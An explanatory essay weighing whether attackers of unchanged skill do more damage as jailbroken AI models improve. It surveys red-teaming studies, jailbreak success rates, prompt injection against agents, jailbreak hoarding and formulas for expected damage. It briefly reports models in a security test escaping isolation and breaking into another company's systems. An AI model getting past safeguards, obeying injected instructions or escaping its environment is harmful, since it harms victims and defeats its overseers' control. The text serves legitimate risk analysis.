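# Do attackers of unchanged skill cause more damage as the AI models they exploit grow more capable?

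## The question and the terms it needs

Developers build protections against harmful use into AI models, but some users find ways around them and can then use whatever the model can do. The harm they cause depends on both their own skill and the model's capability. Capability has risen fast from one generation of models to the next, but it is disputed whether damage rises with it when the users' skill stays the same.

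Suppose a woman with a little knowledge of computer security finds a prompt that gets AI models to help her break into other people's systems. She first tries it on GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, and gets code that mostly fails. Some years later she tries it on Claude Mythos, a far stronger model that Anthropic built in 2026. If the prompt still works, she has a capable assistant, though her own skill hasn't changed. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on when attackers choose to strike, makes the same comparison. It assumes that a technique yielding $100 of illicit profit today would yield $200 once model capability has doubled. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 28 techniques on weaker and stronger Claude models and found that the stronger models generally lost less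 of their ability when jailbroken.

One answer is that damage grows as models become more capable. Another is that attackers whose skill stays the same eventually can't get past the models' protections. A third is that other limits, such as money and materials, keep the damage down.

Attacker skill is what the human attacker knows and can do unaided. It includes expertise in the harmful field and expertise in handling language models, which Anthropic separates in a draft scale for grading attacks on its models because a person can have one without the other. Skill is unchanged when neither kind of expertise improves between model generations. The exploited model is the AI model whose protections the attacker gets past and whose abilities the attacker then uses. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the attacker and the exploited model, which researchers usually measure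 with benchmark scores.

Safeguards are a model's protections against misuse. They include training that teaches the model to refuse, monitoring of use, limits on who gets access, and safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, though how much it has to get past is contested. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a sister model of Mythos, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model past its refusals and had not bypassed its classifiers. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak also has to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is convenient for a company defending its product, but it rests on a real distinction, since a model can be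 coaxed into answering without giving a dangerous answer.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's attempts to break frontier models, Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields accurate harmful information. In its account of the tests on Fable 5, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. It also conceded that narrow jailbreaks get past every safeguard in the industry, and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually.

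Studies of jailbreaks mostly report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Anthropic, for example, says that its first generation of classifiers cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal performance that a model loses when someone jailbreaks it, because an elaborate prompt can make its answers worse. Neither number applies well to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters (the numerical values set by training). Anyone with the hardware can run such a model and remove its safeguards, so they don't need to jailbreak it.

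### A proxy and someone who games it

The idea that a weak opponent can do great damage through a strong system predates chatbots. It belongs to the study of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal but cannot act on it directly. Each possible state s has a true value G(s), but the regulator sees only a measurable proxy, M(s), and permits the states where M(s) reaches some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting states this way breaks the link between M and G.

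They distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes the world into a range where the old relationship fails. A wind gauge that reads low above its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage.
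- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. Someone who builds many windmills on the strength of a wind model changes the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different aims, exploits the gap between proxy and goal.

The first three kinds can affect a regulator acting alone, but the adversarial kind requires an opponent, who may deliberately cause one of the other three.

With AI models, the regulator is the developer, and a state is an exchange between a user and the model. The goal is that no serious harm comes of the exchange. Nobody can observe future harm when the model answers, so the developer relies on a proxy, which is whether the model refused and what verdict the classifier gave. The proxy errs in both directions. Anthropic builds what it calls a safety margin into Fable 5's classifiers, so they block many harmless security requests in order to catch more of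 the harmful ones. Errors in the other direction are harder to see. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, without asking directly how to build a bomb. A test that scores refusals one request at a time would not detect this kind of misuse.

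Manheim and Garrabrant offer a small model of the adversarial case. Write R for the regulator and A for the agent who works against it:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

X is whatever raises the regulator's score without serving the regulator's goal. The agent, knowing the regulator's metric, favours states where X and the agent's own goal are both large. If X averages zero, M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over all possible states, so this preference does nothing for the agent. But the regulator keeps only states with a high M_R, which tend to have a high X. Among those states, M_A and G_A do rise together, and the preference advances the agent's goal. In the paper's words, even weak selection by the agent "hijacks" the regulator's selection, which supplies much of the pressure that causes the loss.

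*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives an example from electricity markets, some of which set prices with a known optimisation procedure. The owner of a few plants or power lines can get the procedure to produce prices that suit them just by timing maintenance, as Enron legally did.

In a jailbreak, the attacker borrows the model's ability. The developer lets the model apply its full ability to any exchange that passes the safeguards, so a harmful request that gets through can be answered as competently as a harmless one. The loss would then depend on the model as well as on the attacker. The analogy with the formula is loose in one respect, because the agent in the formula borrows the regulator's selection on the proxy, which is different from a model's skill at chemistry or code. The formula therefore makes the dependence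 plausible for jailbreaks but cannot establish it.

Manheim argues that many adversarial failures are more serious for more sophisticated agents, and that the rudimentary systems of the time would therefore fail without catastrophe. He also expects simple agents to be easier to exploit for opponents who understand them well. A stronger system might then be harder to fool but cause more damage once fooled, and his toy models don't show which effect is larger.

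AI researchers also use "adversarial Goodhart" for a different danger, in which the AI system manipulates the measure that its training rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term this way, but sets the case aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a person uses the model to game the proxy.

### Total damage and added damage

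Total damage is all the harm attackers do with AI. Added damage is the part they could not have done with other available tools. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

Brown and colleagues turn uplift into a formula. For a set of harmful tasks T,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes by getting round the safeguards of a strong model, and r_weak is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked outright. Some invented numbers show how the two quantities can part. Say that a jailbroken frontier model completes 40 of 100 tasks and a free, unguarded one completes 10. Two years later the figures are 75 and 60. What the attacker can do has risen from 40 tasks to 75, while uplift has halved, from 30 to 15. The reverse can happen as well. If better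 defences defeat the free model entirely and the frontier model still completes 35, the total has fallen and the uplift has grown. An answer about total damage therefore need not hold for added damage.

Anthropic's draft scale grades jailbreaks by what they add to existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have counted as severe. The same jailbreak with the same output would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes the same approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's rating counts only what goes beyond existing tools, so the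 baseline shifts as those tools improve. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic gets a low rating, since black-market services already sell that.

Total damage matters to victims, who suffer whatever its cause, and to people who plan defences. Added damage is more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model or how much to spend on guarding it. Much of the published argument shifts between the two measures.

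Uplift also depends on who uses the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as having a partly built ladder of expertise, money, equipment and access. AI can supply some of the missing rungs. For instance, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges. The same model can therefore make a novice and a state laboratory more dangerous by very different amounts. Anthropic's scale also accounts for this by giving a jailbreak a lower score if the attacker needs expert judgement to pick the few good outputs from many bad ones, because the attacker is still providing the expertise.

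### Two ways to exploit a model

In the opening example, a user misuses her own access to a model to harm other people, and the safeguards stand between her and the model's abilities. An attacker can also turn someone else's model against its owner. This has become practical with AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a company's files. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as though they came from the person it works for. Manheim anticipated the general form of this attack, describing an opponent who feeds a victim agent false evidence or takes control of something it relies on.

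Safeguards against a user who misuses a model have to judge how dangerous a request is, while safeguards against an injection have to judge who made the request. An instruction to forward a file may be innocent from one sender and theft from another. The limit on damage also differs. An outsider who hijacks an agent can do only what the agent's tools and permissions allow, but needs no equipment or account of their own to do it. Evidence about one case therefore transfers poorly to the other.

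Neither case covers a model that does damage without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS notes that the incident combined dangerous capability with a failure of the model to behave as intended, which is a separate risk from misuse.

### What "fixed skill" leaves out

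Real attackers may become more skilled over time. Davies says his own team has responded to each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects any dedicated adversary to do the same. Among ordinary users, however, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that the complexity of jailbreak attempts stayed stable over time and was not significantly higher than that of normal conversation, even in communities that specialise in jailbreaking. Both findings could hold if most people who try jailbreaks learn little and a few professionals learn a great deal. Complexity of wording is a rough gauge of skill, though, since a better attack can be a simpler one. Fixed skill looks like a fair description of the casual majority but not of the few who work at it.

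An attacker can also use an AI model to find jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairings of attacking and target models and found that more capable models are better attackers. Someone whose unaided skill never changes can therefore get better at jailbreaking by switching to a newer, more capable assistant, so model progress affects both the attacker's tools and the target.

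Better models may change who attacks, and when. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that many people with strong security skills leave jailbreaking alone because current models are too weak to be worth the trouble, and that they will join in once this changes. Average attacker skill would then rise with no individual learning anything. The essay adds that an attacker who already has a good jailbreak might save it for a stronger model, and works out for how long. Suppose that the chance of the jailbreak still working halves every h months, and that its value grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

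U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

and it peaks at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at no wait at all if that is negative. For τ the essay takes 4.3 months, the recent doubling time of the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. On that figure waiting pays as soon as a jailbreak's half-life exceeds about three months, and a jailbreak with a half-life of a year is best kept for about thirteen. The essay has no data on hoarding; its author merely thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do it, and concedes that value may grow faster or slower than the formula assumes. If such groups exist, the attacks on record come disproportionately from people with nothing better in reserve, and they understate what safeguards will face when a more capable model arrives.

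## Three answers and the strongest case for each

Saving a jailbreak for a better model makes sense only if the jailbreak will be more useful there. People who expect attackers of unchanged skill to do more damage think it will. Others doubt that the jailbreak will still work by then, or that a better model would help the attacker overcome defenders and shortages of money and materials. Hardly anyone has defended one of these conclusions in full. Most authors defend one or two steps for purposes of their own, so a full statement of each argument has to draw on several sources.

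### Damage grows

The argument that damage grows has five premises:

1. A jailbreak removes a barrier and sets no limit of its own on what the attacker can ask for afterwards.
2. The abilities behind the barrier, such as skill at finding flaws in software, grow with each generation of models.
3. A jailbroken model keeps most of its ability, and newer models keep more than older ones did.
4. Some attackers whose skill has not changed will go on getting past the safeguards.
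5. Those who get through can turn the model's extra ability into extra harm without learning anything.

Therefore attackers of unchanged skill cause more damage as models improve.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, in a paper published in May 2026, supply the evidence that jailbroken models keep their ability. They found that the jailbreak tax, which is the ability a model loses when it is jailbroken, shrank as Claude models became more capable. They therefore recommend that developers stop relying on the tax in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release. They also ask risk assessors not to discount the help a jailbroken model gives unless someone has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. They do not claim that damage has grown.

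*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, from July 2026, argues that some attackers will keep their access as models get stronger. It defines a jailbreak broadly, as any technique that extracts harmful work from a model, including software that splits a harmful task among several AI agents. An attacker using such software doesn't have to persuade a model to do the whole task in a single conversation. The essay compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Attackers stockpile these flaws, which by one estimate last a median of about five years before someone discloses them. The comparison probably overstates the attacker's advantage, because a company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it and update its classifiers for every user at once, whereas a software maker seldom sees anyone exploiting a flaw. According to the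 essay, safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are improving, but new models sometimes still fall to very common jailbreaks.

The argument is strong because it doesn't require anybody to change their behaviour. Developers are already making models more capable, so if the models' safeguards sometimes fail, attackers of the same skill will cause more damage unless something else prevents it.

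An attacker's lack of skill could get in the way, so the argument depends mostly on the premise that a person can turn a model's extra ability into extra harm without learning anything. The essay assumes this in its example of illicit profit. Zhu and colleagues did not test it, because they scored models on multiple-choice biology questions, which measure what a model knows, not what a person could do with the answers. The premise is most plausible where the model does the work itself. CSIS argues that AI can replace skilled attackers in cybersecurity, where a model can operate directly on code, terminals and networks. The premise is least plausible where the model gives advice that somebody then has to carry out by hand.

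When the Anthropic researchers ran a preliminary test with the model working as an agent, the jailbreaks they tried reduced its performance by 40% on average, far more than on most of the exam questions. Jailbreaks may therefore weaken a model most on the kind of long task for which an unskilled attacker most needs it, a problem the argument's supporters have not resolved.

Researchers could test the premise about skill by giving successive generations of unguarded models to similar groups of untrained people and asking them to complete a whole harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one. If the groups with newer models got no further than those with older ones, the argument would fail at this step, no matter how much the models had improved. Flat losses from low-skilled attackers over several generations of models would be weaker evidence against the premise, since such attackers might be few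 or might be holding back.

### The attacker stops succeeding

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ask how far a model has to outstrip its attackers before human-style attacks on it become infeasible. Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. Their paper is an expanded version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, and the argument it supports has four premises:

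1. Getting past a model by prompting it means persuading or outwitting it, so success depends on the capability gap between attacker and model.
2. More capable models follow safety guidelines more reliably and reason better about what a user intends.
3. The ability of models keeps rising, while that of an unaided person stays where it is.
4. Once a model is well ahead of its attacker, attempts rarely succeed.

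Therefore attackers of unchanged skill lose access to the strongest models, and further growth in those models' abilities does them no good.

The main evidence is an experiment in which language models played the part of human attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues cite two other studies that point the same way. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that human-like jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable models, and Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that attacks succeed less often when the target uses more computation for reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues also mention a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues that AI systems will one day be impossible to jailbreak, but they call it maximalist and note that it comes with no empirical evidence. Their own conclusion varies in strength. They write in the abstract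 that attackers of fixed capability "may become ineffective", but elsewhere that such attackers will inevitably become less effective, which means some attacks could still succeed.

This claim is separate from the common one that developers are building better safeguards, and Panfilov and colleagues treat the two trends as independent. Better safeguards take money and attention, which a developer in a hurry might stop providing. Better judgement about users would come with general capability, so the same progress that makes a jailbroken model more dangerous would also make it harder to jailbreak. Manheim left open which effect is larger, and on this argument it is the added resistance to jailbreaking.

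The argument depends on the premise that jailbreaking is a contest of general ability, but the model may lack the information it would need to win. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an attacker who sends fraudulent emails to a company's employees. The attacker uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick people who have posted personal details and write each of them a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The attacker's own software combines them into an attack, and the model has no access to that software. When asked for a persuasive email, the model can't tell marketing from fraud, and greater intelligence would not supply the missing facts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that refusal training is inherently brittle, although they accept that it slows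 down casual attackers.

A defender can partly answer this objection. Developers can recover some of the missing context by monitoring an account over many conversations, and some requests, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, are dangerous in any context. The objection is therefore strongest for fraud and much of computer security, where harmful work looks like ordinary work, and weaker for weapons.

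Another difficulty is that attackers share what they find. Someone can copy a jailbreak devised by a far more skilled person, so her own skill has little effect on whether it works. Panfilov and colleagues themselves note that some strategies discovered by people transfer well between models, although attacking models trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. The capability gap that matters may be the one between the model and the best attacker who publishes.

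Evidence from 2026 also casts doubt on a smooth decline. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign against three Anthropic models, in which an attacking model worked through 7,826 harmful requests with no human expert involved. All three models resisted most attacks. A single persuasive rewording succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5, and 9.5% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Over the whole campaign, Fable 5.1 gave 1,282 harmful answers, about twice Fable 5's 620. Three models from one company can't overturn a trend that Panfilov and colleagues observed across 29 targets, and changes in safety training could easily hide the effect of a modest gain in capability. But the counts do show that a later model can be easier to break than its predecessor. They also show that a low success rate can still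 produce many harmful answers when attempts take little effort, since even the most resistant model gave hundreds.

Panfilov and colleagues' experiment included no human attackers, and their forecast for people depends on an assumed human score on a test of general knowledge. A direct test would have the same people, with no new training, attack successive models whose makers had put similar effort into safeguards. If the attackers' success rate stayed level while the models' general ability rose, the argument would be wrong to treat jailbreaking as a contest of ability between attacker and model.

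### Other limits hold damage down

Writers who expect other limits to hold damage down mostly accept that safeguards fail. The US standards agency calls them "often brittle" in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance for developers. The case for calm rests on what an attacker still has to do after getting the model's help:

1. Serious harm takes a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them.
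2. The other tasks, such as obtaining materials, running equipment and reaching victims, get little easier as models improve.
3. For many of the tasks where a model does help, attackers already have other tools.
4. Defenders can use the same models and gain at least as much from them.

Therefore the damage attackers add by jailbreaking a model grows much more slowly than the model's ability, and in some fields it hardly grows.

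NIST supports the premises about chains of tasks and existing tools. Its draft says that risk depends partly on malicious actors' motives, resources and constraints and on society's defences, and that controls on physical materials may matter far more than the model does. The draft covers only marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, which is close to what added damage measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends that policymakers base their calculations on marginal risk, with search engines as one point of comparison. Neither document concludes that damage will stay low. NIST warns that models can increase the number of people able to take part in malicious activity, which could raise damage without anyone becoming more skilled.

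The most careful account of marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their subject is open-weight models, and they ask how much risk such models add to that of closed models and older technology. An analyst following their method works through six steps:

1. Describe the threat and who poses it.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
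3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, with this list and judged six of the analyses incomplete. They then worked through two cases themselves, and rated the marginal risk low for one of them, the automated search for software flaws. Tools called fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, have found flaws for years, and defenders use these tools too.

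For fake intimate images they rated the risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open image model adapted to a particular person makes the job much easier for non-experts, and many of these models can run on a phone or a laptop. AI-made images had already harmed people by the time the paper appeared. Nobody needed a jailbreak, because the models were open. Otherwise the case fits the argument that damage grows, since a more capable tool let people with little skill do more harm. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore find that the risk is high.

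The low rating for software flaws depends on assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues state openly. They assume that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. They also assume that the offence-defence balance, meaning which side gains more from a given capability, "will not change dramatically as the capabilities of models improve". This last assumption comes close to assuming the answer, because whether greater capability favours attackers is the point in dispute. It was easier to defend in February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. By 2026, according to CSIS, AI could find and exploit flaws at a speed and scale beyond teams of human experts.

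Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government measures. They are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt it. They concede that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse is instead based on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

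Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of the internet. Worms and viruses completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders eventually caught up through better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws. This history supports their point that defences recover, but teenagers did enormous damage with powerful tools and networks before that happened. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They call for investment in defending such places and acknowledge that the US government has a poor record of doing so. They predict that damage can stay low if someone does this defensive work.

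In biology and nuclear weapons, the argument rests mainly on the premise that physical steps stay hard. Computer attacks have few physical steps, so the argument there depends almost entirely on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do. The evidence on that is mixed. CSIS reports that after the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work that would otherwise have taken days. It also reports on a US defence agency's contest for automated security tools. Even in that contest, which was built around defence, the entries found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 patches, and an attacker needs only to find a flaw.

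The argument for physical limits would fail if untrained people completed laboratory work with a model's help that similar people could not complete without it. The computer security argument would be undermined if losses rose with each generation of models and stayed high after defenders had had the same models for some time. Losses that rose briefly and then fell would fit the history that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

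The premise about existing tools applies only to added damage, while physical barriers and good defences also limit total damage.

### Where the three views part

Someone could accept a good deal from all three arguments. An attacker might get through less often, gain more each time, and still run into a shortage of materials. The disagreements are about the size of each effect, and they come down to seven questions:

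1. Does the success rate fall faster than the harm from each success rises? The decline that Panfilov and colleagues expect and the rising value that the essay on hoarded jailbreaks assumes can both be real, and damage could then go either way.
2. Do more capable models resist human attackers better, or have researchers seen this only when weaker models play the attacker? Shared jailbreaks and uneven safeguards could each break the pattern.
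3. Does a jailbroken model keep its ability on the long tasks an attacker cares about, as it mostly does on exam questions?
4. Can a person whose skill has not changed use the extra ability? Those who expect damage to grow need the answer to be yes, and those who rely on physical limits expect it to be no in biology and are less sure about computer security.
5. Have people of limited skill already done more damage with newer models? A thin record could mean that other limits hold, that safeguards work, or that capable attackers are waiting.
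6. How much of what a jailbreak unlocks could the attacker have got elsewhere?
7. Do the same arguments apply when the attacker hijacks someone else's AI agent? A lack of money or equipment may hold such an attacker back less, and a model that is good at judging what its user intends may still be fooled about who is giving the instruction.

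## A calculation that shows when damage rises, levels off or falls

A short formula can set a falling success rate against a rising harm from each success:

expected damage = N × p × v

N is the number of attempts attackers make in a given period, p is the chance that a jailbreak works, and v is the harm an attacker of a given skill can then do with the model. Skill affects damage through v. A chemist and a complete beginner may get past the same safeguards with the same prompt, but the chemist can probably do more with the answers. A more capable model may raise v a lot for one of them and hardly at all for the other.

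Suppose that N stays the same from year to year. Damage then rises only if v grows faster, in proportion, than p falls. If p halves, v has to more than double. If p falls by a tenth, v has to rise by more than a ninth. Writing p′ and v′ for the rates at which the two change, damage rises when

v′/v > −p′/p

This condition doesn't include today's level of damage, so an analyst can work out the direction of the trend without knowing that level.

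Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a more detailed formula of this kind, to help a developer argue that its safeguards keep risk low. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and estimate the yearly harm from them as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after an amount of work t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Uplift is the difference between R with the model and R without it.

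In this calculation, safeguards slow the attacker down. Suppose a novice needs r answers and sends Q requests a day. Getting the answers takes r/Q days with an unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) days with a guarded one, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The developer estimates E(r) by paying a red team to get past the safeguards. The novice's chance of success after r answers is the same in both cases, but some novices give up before getting that far. Safeguards that take an afternoon to get past therefore hardly change R, while safeguards that take months could remove most of the risk.

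Clymer and colleagues also hold the number of attempts fixed. They let a better model raise the chance of success but keep D fixed. Since that chance can't exceed one, damage is limited. If novices already succeeded half the time with a current model, a perfect model could at most double the damage they do. That makes sense for a single catastrophic act, but less so for fraud, where someone who succeeds can move on to another victim.

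The Frontier Model Forum's rating scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, also rates the severity of a jailbreak separately from the likelihood that attackers will find and use it. It adds the two scores, which is equivalent to multiplying severity by likelihood only if each extra point on either score represents an increase by the same factor.

### A year of progress

This calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the works cited. It assumes that capability doubles every 4.3 months, or 2.8 times a year. The essay on hoarded jailbreaks uses the same doubling time, which METR (2026) measured over the period since 2023. The calculation also assumes that the chance a jailbreak works halves every h months, so after a year it has fallen to a sixteenth of its starting value if h = 3 and to half if h = 12.

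The remaining quantity is the value of a successful jailbreak. It might double whenever capability doubles, which multiplies it by 6.9 over the year. It might instead start at one unit and gain another with each doubling of capability, as in the essay on hoarded jailbreaks, reaching 3.8 units after a year. Or it might stop rising at twice its starting level because something other than the model limits the attacker. The table shows damage after 12 months as a multiple of damage at the start, with attempts constant.

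| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Value doubles with capability | Each doubling adds one unit | Value stops at twice its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Never stops working | 6.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

In the row for six months, the model and the jailbreak are the same in every column, yet damage rises by 70%, falls slightly or halves, depending on the shape of the value curve. If the chance halves every h months, it reduces damage by the same share each month. If value doubles whenever capability does, it increases damage by a constant share each month too. For as long as both trends last, damage therefore grows if h is longer than 4.3 months, shrinks if h is shorter, and stays level if h is exactly 4.3 months.

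If each doubling adds one unit of value, the first raises value by 100%, the second by 50% and the third by 33%. These percentage gains shrink while the percentage losses don't, so damage eventually falls however long the half-life is. With h = 12, damage peaks after about 13 months at 1.9 times its starting level and returns to that level a little after month 40. If value stops growing once it has doubled, damage peaks after 4.3 months at about 1.6 times its starting level, returns to that level after a year and keeps falling. People who agree about how capable models are and how long jailbreaks last can therefore still disagree about whether damage will grow.

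The choice of doubling time matters most in the first column. Using METR's shorter estimate of 89 days, for the period since 2024, raises the entry for a three-month half-life and a value that doubles with capability from 0.43 to 1.1, which turns a steep fall into a slight increase. The entry beside it rises only from 0.24 to 0.32. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3. The calculation uses only the growth rate, so uncertainty about the lengths matters less.

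A bigger problem is that METR doesn't measure harm. Its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Models may improve more slowly at everyday work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real tasks models could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If an attacker's work is as messy as those tasks, the value of a jailbreak could lag well behind measured capability.

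There is less evidence on h. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts that people had shared online against successive versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the main communities worked about as well on the June 2023 version as on the March one, but about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November version. If all those prompts had worked before, the half-life was about 2.7 months counted from June or 4.4 months counted from March, both close to the top row of the table. However, the loss came in one step, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time. That is a very small sample, but it would make sense for obscure jailbreaks to last longer than famous ones. Half-lives estimated from public prompts are probably too short for jailbreaks that are kept secret.

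A smooth halving is a simplification. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* found that success dropped sharply once the target outscored the attacker, and Davies attributes most of the recent gains to developers' effort, which can vary between releases.

The chance may also stop falling. If it never drops below a quarter of its starting level, damage would pass its starting level again after 13 months and then keep growing, even with a three-month half-life and with each doubling adding only one unit of value. Uneven safeguards could create such a floor. In July 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up against its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Attackers can pick whichever model offers the largest p × v, so better safeguards at one company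 reduce damage only to the extent that the poorly guarded alternatives are less useful.

The number of attempts, N, could also change. Twice as many attempts would double every entry in the table, and 2.3 times as many would cancel the fall to 0.43. Attempts could also decline, since novices who spend weeks without getting past the safeguards may lose interest.

### When it pays to wait

Someone with a private jailbreak faces the same tradeoff, since waiting makes the jailbreak more valuable but less likely to still work. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives the best wait as h/ln 2 − τ months, where h is the jailbreak's half-life and τ is the doubling time of capability. After a wait of Δ months, each further month reduces the expected value by a share ln 2/h, because the jailbreak may stop working, and raises it by a share 1/(τ + Δ), because models improve. The gain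 shrinks as Δ grows, and the best time to use the jailbreak is when the gain equals the loss.

For a half-life of 12 months, that moment comes after about 13 months. Damage in the table's middle column peaks at the same time, because both calculations multiply the same two curves. Waiting that long makes the jailbreak worth 1.9 times as much in expectation as using it today. Waiting six months makes it worth 1.7 times as much, so an impatient attacker loses little by using it then.

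The result depends heavily on the assumption that value rises linearly. If value doubled each time capability doubled, the expected value of a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life would rise for as long as the trends continued, so the attacker would keep waiting and never use it. If value stopped rising at twice its starting level, the attacker would do best to wait 4.3 months.

Advice never to attack is absurd, and the formula gives it partly because it leaves out impatience. An attacker who values money a year from now at half as much as money today should wait a little over four months, not 13. The formula also gives an odd result for software exploits, a wait of nearly seven years when their median life is the five years that the essay cites. And an attacker can't easily tell which half-life applies. The Intercept (2017) reported that in a RAND Corporation study, a quarter of exploits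 lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more, with no pattern to show which would last.

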